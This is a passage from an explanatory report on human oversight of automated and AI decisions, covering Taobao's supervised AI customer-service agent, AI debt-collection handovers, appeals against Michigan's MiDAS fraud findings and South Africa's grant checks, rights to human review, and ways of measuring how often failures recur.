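The reviewers' catch rates in the last two rows are invented, but the break-even rate of about 51% is not. The more sensitive screen more than triples the reviewers' workload, and if that pushes their catch rate below the break-even rate, they would catch fewer errors than with the old screen. Their catch rate is also more likely to fall because errors would make up only 9% of the files they read, down from 25%.

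The agency has to measure the 60% on flagged errors, because people may do worse on the errors that the software misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the scan as clear. They also spent less time looking at the cancer. Staff who audit unflagged cases should therefore not know that the software passed those cases.

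Even then, the auditors have the hardest job, because errors are so rare among unflagged cases. The earlier estimate of 37 misses a month was based on the auditors finding every error in their sample. If they find only 60%, the estimate rises to about 62.

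## When does handing a customer over to a person work?

When a caseworker corrects a benefit file, the claimant often doesn't yet know that anything was wrong. In a customer service chat, the customer has already been dealing with the software when a person takes over, and may have explained the same problem three times. The person has to solve the problem and win back the customer's patience.

The most detailed evidence on such takeovers comes from a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese shopping platform. The researchers published the results in May 2026.

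### The Taobao experiment

Taobao first let an AI agent talk to customers directly in May 2024, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Only 5.8% of incoming chats were eligible for the AI agent, and the system sent the rest straight to a person. More than half of the chats the agent handled in the experiment were about payments.

Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI agent in eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. The experiment lasted 17 days, and the data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before it began.

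The AI agent inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and proposed a solution from Taobao's standard procedures. Supervisors followed its chats on a dedicated screen, with about three chats open at a time. There were three routes to a takeover:

- One program tracked what the customer wanted, and handed the chat to the supervisor if the request went beyond the AI agent's abilities.
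- Another program looked for frustration or doubt in the customer's messages, and handed over the chat when it found them.
- The supervisor could step in at any time without waiting for either program.

The supervisor then finished the chat. In one example, a customer had paid 653 yuan and got back only 598. The AI agent apologised, received a screenshot of the refund and replied that there was no problem with it. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and returned the rest of the money.

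Overall, eligible chats were 16.8% shorter when the AI agent handled them under supervision, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower out of five. Alibaba uses the share of customers who come back about the same issue within seven days as a sign of whether it solved the problem. That share rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so a small increase is quite possible.

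The chats that supervisors handled themselves were 1.8% shorter than the control group's, and their ratings were 0.091 points higher. Supervisors also switched away from them less often. Because these chats made up 94% of the total, their small gain in ratings offset the large loss in the eligible chats, and the average rating across all chats did not clearly change. If both effects stayed the same size, ratings would fall overall once the AI agent handled more than about 18% of chats.

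### Comparing the routes

The researchers compared 11,069 chats started by the AI agent with chats that control workers handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on the issue, how calm or annoyed the first message was, and the histories of the customer and worker. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
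|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover because the problem was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Takeover because a program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Takeover on the supervisor's own judgement | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The researchers estimated the changes in chat length with a model of the logarithm of time and read its coefficients directly as percentages, which is close enough only for small changes. When the coefficients are converted exactly, chats with a frustration alarm were about 50% longer, and chats with no takeover were about 48% shorter.

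Takeover worked best when the AI agent met a problem it couldn't solve. Those chats took longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats that a person handled throughout, and were no more likely to come back. Ratings fell when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, but by much less than when a frustration alarm prompted the takeover.

Customers whose chats had no takeover came back no more often than those who had dealt with a person, yet they gave much lower ratings. Judging the AI agent only by whether it solves the problem would miss this dissatisfaction, which the researchers suggest came from how the agent communicated. Neither the programs nor the supervisor identified a reason to intervene in those conversations. Weighted by their share of the total, these chats account for about two-thirds of the loss in ratings, so better takeovers alone would leave most of the loss in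 place.

### Did supervisors take over too late?

Frustration alarms tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already clearly annoyed. The other takeovers came much earlier, when customers were less annoyed.

Workers also seem to have tried less after a frustration alarm. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover. A language model rated them as proactive (for example, explaining something without being asked) in 44% of these chats and about 57% of the others. By the model's ratings, they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. For each measure, its ratings matched those of human raters in more than 90% of a sample of 500 chats.

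The researchers think workers held back because they expected to fail. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people become passive after coming to believe that nothing they do will make a difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that turning a customer's mood around is very hard and that workers know it.

That is believable, but we can't tell from the chat records what the workers were thinking. A drop of one message in ten is modest, and by the time of a late takeover the customer may already have sent the order number and a screenshot, leaving the worker less to ask about. Workers also contributed a smaller share of the whole conversation after a frustration alarm (43%) than when the problem was beyond the AI agent (65%), but anyone who joins a conversation late will have a smaller share.

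A bigger problem with blaming the timing is that Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but not takeovers to chats. Matching made the chats similar at the start, but a frustration alarm depends on what happens later. Suppose two customers politely ask about a refund, but only one is entitled to it. The other might have become just as angry if a person had handled the chat. But that chat could easily be matched with the entitled customer's, and the takeover would then appear to have caused the anger. Supervisors may also have chosen to step in where they thought they could help.

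Late takeover is therefore a plausible cause of the poor results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba could test this by making the frustration alarm more sensitive in a random half of the AI agent's chats, then comparing all the chats in each half, including those with no alarm. It should also count the extra staff time, because a more sensitive alarm would interrupt some chats that the AI agent would have finished alone.

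### A handover assigned at random

A consumer lender in China uses both staff and AI to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the lender randomly assigned these borrowers to two groups. AI called one group until the fifth day after the missed payment, and then people took over. People made all the calls to the other group.

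By day five, the lender had recovered less from borrowers called by AI than from those called by people, a gap equal to 12% of the overdue amount. Human callers then closed most of the gap, cutting it to 2% by day ten and 0.8% by day 30, but the rest barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Starting with a weak human caller, such as an inexperienced one, did not have such a lasting effect.

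This is stronger evidence than the Taobao comparison that a person can repair most, but perhaps not all, of the damage from a bad start with AI. It doesn't show whether an earlier handover would have worked better, because every handover came on day six. The callers were also trying to get people to pay rather than help them, and the speech software dated from around 2021.

Improving the AI did not improve the final result. After one upgrade, the AI callers had collected three percentage points more by day five, but the people who took over on day six collected three points less. Choi and colleagues explain that the better AI left these people with the more difficult borrowers. Managers who judge staff by the results of their takeovers should expect those results to get worse when the AI improves, even if staff work as well as before.

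### What has to come with the handover

Customers dislike having to start again. In a survey by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, they preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first worker explains the problem to the next before leaving, to a "cold" transfer with no explanation. They preferred it even if they had to wait longer. The survey records what people say they want, which may differ from how they react when they are waiting.

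According to Dada and colleagues, chatbots typically can't provide a warm transfer. A current language model can at least write a summary for the person taking over. That person still needs the original records, because the summary may repeat the mistake that made the takeover necessary.

The customer also has to realise that a person has arrived. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment in which 138 customer service workers received replies suggested by AI. They answered 22% faster, which was usually welcome. But when a chatbot had already failed to help, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Before delaying replies on purpose, a company could try having the worker give a name and mention a detail of the problem.

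Good communication is not enough if the worker can't fix the problem. In the same experiment, AI suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining again, because many of those complaints came from recurring faults such as failed deliveries. A benefit claimant whose payment has stopped gains little from reaching a sympathetic person who can only read out the decision. The agency should hand the claimant to someone with the authority to restore the payment.

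### Should supervisors specialise?

Taobao's supervisors watched the AI agent and also handled their own chats. A company could instead have some workers only supervise. They might notice an annoyed customer sooner because they would not be busy with another chat. The Taobao researchers think this would be most useful where frustration is common or where a late takeover has serious consequences.

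But specialists could lose touch with ordinary work and lose the skills they need to take over a chat. They would also spend much of their time with customers the software had already let down. Lu says companies would have to consider these workers' morale, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition. The strain would depend on how the company defined the job. Only about 13% of the takeovers on Taobao followed a frustration alarm, so someone who supervised all kinds of chats would have an easier time than someone who received only angry customers.

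The chats that supervisors handled themselves got better ratings, which suggests a benefit to having the same workers supervise the AI agent and handle chats. However, the experiment had no group that only supervised, so it can't show which arrangement is better. A sensible compromise would be for workers to rotate between shifts spent only supervising and shifts spent on ordinary chats. This would keep their knowledge fresh and give the AI agent's chats someone's full attention, though a company should test it on some of its teams first.

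### When AI only suggests the replies

Alibaba had tried a different division of work a few months earlier. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from January and February 2024 with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. About half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Customers saw only what a worker chose to send, so the assistant never had to hand a customer over to a worker.

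Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, and their chats were 1.1% shorter. Ratings rose by 0.042 points, and repeat contacts within three days did not clearly change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers to solve problems.

The two experiments differ too much to show that AI should advise workers rather than talk to customers itself, even though ratings rose slightly with the assistant and fell by 0.412 points in the later experiment. The assistant dealt with returns, refunds and other problems after a sale, while the AI agent's chats were mostly about payments. The assistant also saved much less time. The comparison does suggest that a company can use AI in customer service without lowering customers' ratings.

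The assistant helped on average, but its effect varied widely between workers. Ratings rose by 0.812 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest prior ratings, and fell by 0.283 points for the fifth with the highest. The top workers' customers were also slightly more likely to come back. When these workers used the assistant, they answered more slowly and seem to have spent more time in other chats.

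Some of this pattern may have nothing to do with AI. Workers chosen for an unusually bad or good month usually perform closer to their own average in the next one. The lowest group's average rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimate counts nearly all of that rise as an effect of the assistant. The true gain for weak workers and the true loss for strong ones could both be smaller than estimated.

### What newer AI agents change

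The Taobao AI agent is more than two years old, and AI has improved a lot since it was built. Lu told Tuck School of Business that companies were still far from being able to fully automate customer service. A newer field test shows that a person may now be needed less often.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, November 2026) reports on an AI agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. For eight days, the company randomly sent customers to either the AI agent or its older bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The AI agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. Repeat contacts within 48 hours were also lower, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%, so customers were not simply giving up and coming back later. In a separate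 check of 722 parts of conversations, experts found critical errors in 0.7%.

These are large improvements, but the test covered one narrow subject and compared the AI agent with another bot. It can't show whether customers would have been happier with a person from the start, or whether takeovers after a frustration alarm now go better than they did on Taobao. The conversations that still reach a person are probably harder on average, as they were for the debt collectors.

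The work behind this AI agent suggests one way to hand over earlier. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual statements from past staff replies against the documents and customer records available to the AI agent. They could not fully verify about a quarter of the statements, and roughly half of the gaps involved missing or incomplete customer records. The company can give the AI agent access to some of those records, but only staff can see others. When a question depends on a staff-only record, the AI agent can pass it to a person immediately, before the customer gets frustrated.

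## Do complaints, appeals and rights to human review catch failures?

A Taobao customer who gets a wrong answer can object in the same chat, but someone whose benefit stops usually has to find out why and then complain or appeal. In these cases, the person reporting the error is the one it has hurt, and they often know something the agency doesn't, for example that the tax record on file belongs to someone else.

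For a complaint to catch a failure, the person has to learn of the decision, understand it, contest it in time and reach someone who can change it. The agency then has to look for the same error in other people's cases. Northern Express (2025) describes Martin, a Michigan claimant who had to report her part-time pay while she collected unemployment benefit. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the state's software classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin won her case after a year and a half, but she learned the details of the claim against her only at the very end. If the first letter had shown both sets of figures, she could probably have explained the difference in one phone call.

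Some people drop out at each stage of an appeal, and the losses compound. Suppose the invented benefit agency wrongly stops 100 people's payments. If 80% of them read the letter, 70% of those understand it, 50% of those appeal in time and 60% of those reach someone who corrects the error, only about 17 people get their money back (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17). Even a tribunal that never made a mistake would raise the total only to 28, because the other 72 people would not have appealed in time.

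### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the decisions that nobody appealed, though agencies and their critics both like to quote it. In the table, three hypothetical agencies each refuse 10,000 claims and receive 200 appeals, half of them against correct refusals.

| Agency | Wrong refusals | Appeals from people wrongly refused | Appeals that succeed | Overturn rate | True error rate |
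|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| B | 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| C | 3,000 | 100 | 2 | 1% | 30% |

Agencies A and B have identical appeal records, although B makes six times as many errors. At A, one in five people who were wrongly refused appealed, compared with one in 30 at B, perhaps because B's letters are harder to understand. Agency C makes as many errors as B, but its tribunal repeats the checks that produced them, so almost every appeal fails. A manager who saw only C's appeal record might conclude that its decisions were excellent.

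People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong evidence, free time or a good adviser are more likely to appeal, and those without a phone or a fixed address are less likely. If the tribunal's reversals are right, the number of successful appeals is the minimum number of errors. To estimate the rest, an agency has to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

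### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud and set penalties. The state reviewed all of the resulting fraud determinations, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

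| Who made the fraud finding | Findings that nobody appealed | Share the state later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 70% of these findings, or roughly 44,000. Another 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrong findings.

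The overturn rate was misleading here too. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state auditor's review in which only 8% of appeals affirmed the fraud finding, and describes this as a 92% error rate. Among the findings that nobody appealed, the rate was lower but still 70%. The Associated Press (2017) reported a figure of 93% for the fully automated findings, from a review that had covered only 22,427 cases by then.

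A reversal did not always mean the claimant was entitled to the money. In most cases, the state decided that people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud.

The 85% and 44% figures can't show that the investigators halved the error rate, because the review covered only people who received a penalty and left out anyone an investigator had cleared. If 85 of every 100 accusations sent to investigators were false, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of those 85 and confirm all 15 true ones to reach a 44% error rate, which would be excellent work. But if only 44 of every 100 were false, investigators who approved everything would have produced the same rate.

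The evidence is better on why the investigators' findings were wrong. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases handled by staff to the agency's averaging of a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant would appear to have hidden work while claiming. An investigator who relies on the same average will reach the same false conclusion.

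The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Michigan then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers were often reluctant to supply them, so some reversed findings may have been correct but impossible to prove.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. An agency can catch errors like these by hearing from the claimant before it decides. But many claimants in Michigan had no fair chance to respond even afterwards. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

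### South Africa's million appeals a month

In South Africa, people appeal in large numbers, but almost none win. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to working-age adults with little or no income. The country's social security agency, SASSA, has taken applications only online since April 2022, and software vets them. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) describes two automated checks.

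The first check compares applicants with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. An applicant who appears in one of them may be refused even if the entry is out of date. Under the second check, an applicant doesn't qualify if more than R624 entered their bank account that month. This check ignores why the money arrived, so a loan, or cash that an applicant is holding for a relative, counts as income. If the two checks give different results, the bank check prevails.

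An applicant has 90 days to appeal to a tribunal, which is also done online. The rules forbid any evidence that the applicant did not provide with the original application, and the application form has no place for extra documents. So if someone lost the grant because a cousin's R700 passed through her account, she can't send the tribunal a letter from the cousin.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the latest figures from the lawyer for the two organisations challenging the rules: there are a million appeals a month and the tribunal refuses 99% of them, which leaves about 10,000 successful appeals a month. For comparison, Twala's judgment cites a 2021 estimate, submitted by the same organisations, that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%.

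The estimate is old and comes from one side of the dispute. A 99% refusal rate could also mean that most people who appeal are ineligible. The overturn rate alone can't establish whether the refusals were correct, as agency C showed. SASSA could find out by taking a random sample of refused applicants and asking them what the deposits were for. But both sides accepted in court that the databases were unreliable, which is good reason to suspect the checks.

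Judge Twala ruled in January 2025 that the online-only rule, the ban on new evidence and both automated checks were unconstitutional. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices. Removing the word "not" from the rules allowed new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

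The government appealed on other points. Roberts reports that its lawyers argued that online applications and database checks prevent fraud, that staff could never process 15 million people a month by hand, and that payments would stop if the court ordered a different method. They also said that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct their details in the relevant database. Twala had called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's own records up to date. The objection about scale is more serious, but staff would not have to vet everyone if a checkpoint accepted a letter from the minority who appeal.

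The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people receive the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the case, claims that the Treasury has meanwhile pressed SASSA to extend similar checks to other grants.

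### What the law promises

Several laws give people a right to involve a human in an automated decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

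The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. As Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains, the old law banned such decisions with narrow exceptions, while the new one generally permits them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets out the new rules in four articles:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".
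- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D allows a minister to specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

Article 22C covers most of what someone needs to challenge a decision, but it does not require the organisation to look for other people affected by the same problem. It also does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. HMRC, for example, told auditors that staff had made each Child Benefit suspension. Its 2025 suspensions fall under the old law in any case, because the new articles are not retroactive.

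Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it gives the person affected by a decision no right to a review. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include deciding who gets public benefits. The date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

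### Can a right to review make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm by making people comfortable with systems nobody should use. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

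According to Green, the first approach is easy to evade, because an agency can add a clerk who approves everything. South Africa shows how little such a rule can achieve. By Green's account, the country has had a default ban on solely automated decisions since 2020, yet software still vets applicants for the grant, and Twala's ruling against the automated checks was based on the constitution.

Green thinks that "meaningful" oversight is not much better. None of the documents defined the term, and most experiments suggest that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, as many of the reviewers in earlier sections were. A right to request a review also helps people only after they have been harmed. They have to lose the money, find the time and knowledge to ask for a human reviewer, and then wait.

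Green also objects that human oversight shifts the blame. The Austrian employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the detectives could have done better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use software they knew was unreliable.

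Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing that it is trustworthy and that the decision is suited to an algorithm. Green would give algorithms a smaller role in decisions that depend more on individual circumstances. If staff are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need experiments showing that they can, and a plan to keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the proposal. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

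Michigan's system would probably have failed this test. Fraud depends on what a claimant intended, which software can't determine from wage records. A trial on a few hundred old cases with known weekly wages would also have exposed the averaging error, whether a person or the software made the final decision.

The best reply to Green is that a person hearing an appeal has a different job from a person checking an algorithm's output. Most of the experiments he cites test whether people can spot a bad prediction using roughly the same information as the software. In a proper appeal, the claimant brings facts that the software never had. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency notes that such facts often emerge at hearings. Green also cites research in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he acknowledges the argument that individual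 justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context.

This reply applies to appeals in which a reviewer receives new evidence and can act on it, not to those in which a clerk reruns the same database search. Green's point about timing still largely holds, although an agency can reduce the harm by continuing payments until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

Approval in advance can miss later changes to a service. HMRC included an early payroll check when it tested its travel-data exercise, but dropped the check before the full rollout. An elected body that had approved the pilot might never have heard of the change, but thousands of claimants noticed its effects. Green does not propose abolishing human oversight, and an agency could reasonably adopt both his approval process and a strong right of appeal.

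### From one complaint to the other cases

A successful appeal in Michigan cancelled one fraud finding but did not stop the software from making the same mistake about someone else. The agency says it ended fully automated findings in August 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* dates the change to September and attributes it to pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit.

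Complaints are a reasonable way to detect widespread faults, even when few people complain, but a poor way to detect rare ones. Suppose each person affected by a fault has a 2% chance of getting a complaint through to someone who understands it. If the fault affects 200 people, the agency has a 98% chance of receiving at least one such complaint (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) and should expect about four. If it affects only five people, the chance is about 10%. The agency can get much more out of each complaint by searching for similar cases.

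Four complaints handled by four caseworkers can look like four unrelated mistakes. Caseworkers in the invented agency should record the cause of each error they correct, such as "software added a zero to the wage", and someone should search for similar errors. A search for wages that suddenly rose tenfold would take minutes, and it would find people who never opened the letter. It might also help the agency trace the errors to the document reader.

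The number of complaints is harder to interpret than their content. HMRC's managers noticed their problem because phone calls rose, but a fall could mean either that the service had improved or that people had given up. Similarly, an agency that rewrites its letters in plain English should expect more appeals, even if it makes no more errors than before.

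## How is the recurrence of a failure measured?

After an agency repairs a fault revealed by a complaint, managers want to know whether the failure will recur. They first have to decide what counts as the same failure, because different definitions can give different counts from the same set of incidents.

### What counts as the same failure

Suppose the invented agency's document reader records a claimant's monthly wage of £310 as £3,100, and her payment stops. Engineers repair the reader. Over the next six months, six more incidents are discovered, one of them at another agency that uses the same software.

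| Incident after the repair | Same claimant | Same harm, this agency | Same cause, this agency | Same cause, any agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first claimant's payment stops again because of a stranger's tax record | Yes | Yes | | |
| B's payment stops because the reader adds a zero to a wage | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C's payment stops because the reader adds a zero to a wage | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
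| D gets too much because the reader adds a zero to childcare costs | | | Yes | Yes |
| E's payment stops because a rule does not fit the household | | Yes | | |
| F's payment stops at the other agency because the reader adds a zero to a wage | | | | Yes |
| Recurrences | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The agency should judge the repair by counting the three incidents with the same cause. The four wrongful suspensions matter more to claimants, who don't care which step went wrong. The software's supplier should look at the last column, since F's case suggests the fault is in the product.

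An agency can also define a cause so narrowly that nothing ever counts as a recurrence. If B, C and D all sent documents in a new layout, a manager could say that the old fault, adding zeros to documents in the old layout, had gone for good. The agency should therefore write down its definition before it sees the results. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. Using it, the agency might count how many of each month's renewals in which the software reads a document have an amount with an added zero.

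### Variants in the AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database so that companies could learn from one another's failures instead of repeating them. Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, imagined a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies many people. The editors of the AI Incident Database could not keep up if they recorded every misidentification as a separate incident, so the paper proposed recording later cases as "variants" of the first. It defined a variant as having the same causes as a known incident, doing similar harm and involving the same AI system. The database's current definition requires only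 "substantially similar" causes and harms, but the system must still be the same.

By that definition, B and C are variants of the first claimant's incident. D is not, because an overpayment is a different harm. F is a variant only if two agencies' copies of the reader count as the same system, which the definition leaves unclear. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system is still the same one after an update, and most repairs are updates.

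A harder problem is that editors rarely know the cause. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack the activity logs and system details that an investigator would need. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe reports that group car crashes together without the technical details to distinguish them, though one car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a stop sign. Even the companies involved may not know the cause if their logs were incomplete.

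Editors also have to decide where one incident ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between recording this as one event and recording a separate event for each family. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the counting of repeats as unsolved.

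Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) built a tool that ranks likely matches between new reports and known incidents by the similarity of their text. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, they note that editors do this matching by hand and may judge inconsistently. The tool should help editors recognise two articles about one event, but it is less likely to reveal that two events share a cause unless the articles mention it.

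### Rates, gaps and repeat contacts

Once an organisation has a definition, it can divide the number of incidents by the exposure. Suppose the invented agency's software recorded living claimants as dead and stopped their payments 12 times in 200,000 renewals. The rate is 6 per 100,000 renewals.

Anyone can be wrongly recorded as dead, so every renewal counts towards the exposure. For misread payslips, the exposure should be the number of payslips, because adding thousands of pensioners without payslips would lower the rate per renewal even if the system read payslips no better. For robotaxis that illegally pass school buses, the number of encounters with stopped school buses is a better measure of exposure than miles driven.

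The time between incidents gives the same information. At 10,000 renewals a month, the agency recorded a living person as dead about once every seven weeks. If such incidents happen at random, about 14% of the gaps will be more than twice the average, so a gap of more than three months would not be unusual.

Customer service departments often count repeat contacts within a fixed period, such as the seven days Alibaba used on Taobao. The period has to suit the service. A shopper may notice a missing refund within a week, but someone on a monthly benefit may not discover that the agency has repeated an underpayment until the next payday. A monthly benefit might therefore need a period of at least 35 days. Because the agency would have to wait the full period for everyone it counts, it could not finish its figures for June until August. As with complaints, a fall in repeat contacts can also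 mean that people have given up.

### When no incidents follow a fix

Suppose the agency changes how it matches death records, and the next 50,000 renewals produce no incidents. At the old rate, it would expect three (50,000 × 6/100,000), but it would see none by chance about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Five months without an incident is therefore encouraging, but the change may have had no effect.

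The rule of three gives an upper limit for the rate when nothing has happened. If each case has a probability p of going wrong, the probability of no incidents in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. Under the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

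For the agency, the limit is 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000, which is the same as the old rate. If the next 50,000 renewals are also free of incidents, the limit halves to 3 per 100,000. To bring it down to 1 per 100,000, the agency would need 300,000 renewals without an incident, which would take two and a half years. As a rough guide, a record without incidents is weak evidence that the rate has fallen until the old rate would have produced at least three incidents.

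The old rate is uncertain because it comes from only 12 incidents. The agency can allow for this by calculating the probability that all 12 would occur before the fix if the fix made no difference. The earlier period contains 80% of the renewals, so the probability is 0.8¹², or about 7%. After 100,000 renewals without an incident since the fix, it would be about 0.8%.

These calculations depend on three assumptions:

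- Incidents are independent. If the 12 incidents came from four faulty files that each affected three people, the agency should count files. It would have expected one faulty file in 50,000 renewals, and chance alone would produce none 37% of the time.
- The underlying rate is constant. If most faulty death records arrive in winter, a clean summer shows very little.
- Staff record every incident. If they record only half, the upper limit on the true rate doubles to 12 per 100,000.

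Late reports can also make the period after a fix look better than it was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports about autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database arrived an average of 170 days after the event. With delays like that, the agency's five clean months may have had incidents that nobody has reported yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long.

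The rule of three also leaves out what the agency knows about the fix. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include such knowledge, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose, for simplicity, that the fix either removed the cause completely or did nothing. If engineers had replayed the 12 old cases and gave the fix a 50% chance of having worked, 50,000 clean renewals would raise their confidence to 95%. If the fix was an email reminding staff to be careful, and they gave it a 10% chance, the same record would raise that to only 69%. People who design a fix tend to think well of it, so someone else should choose the starting probability.

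### Why a count can mislead

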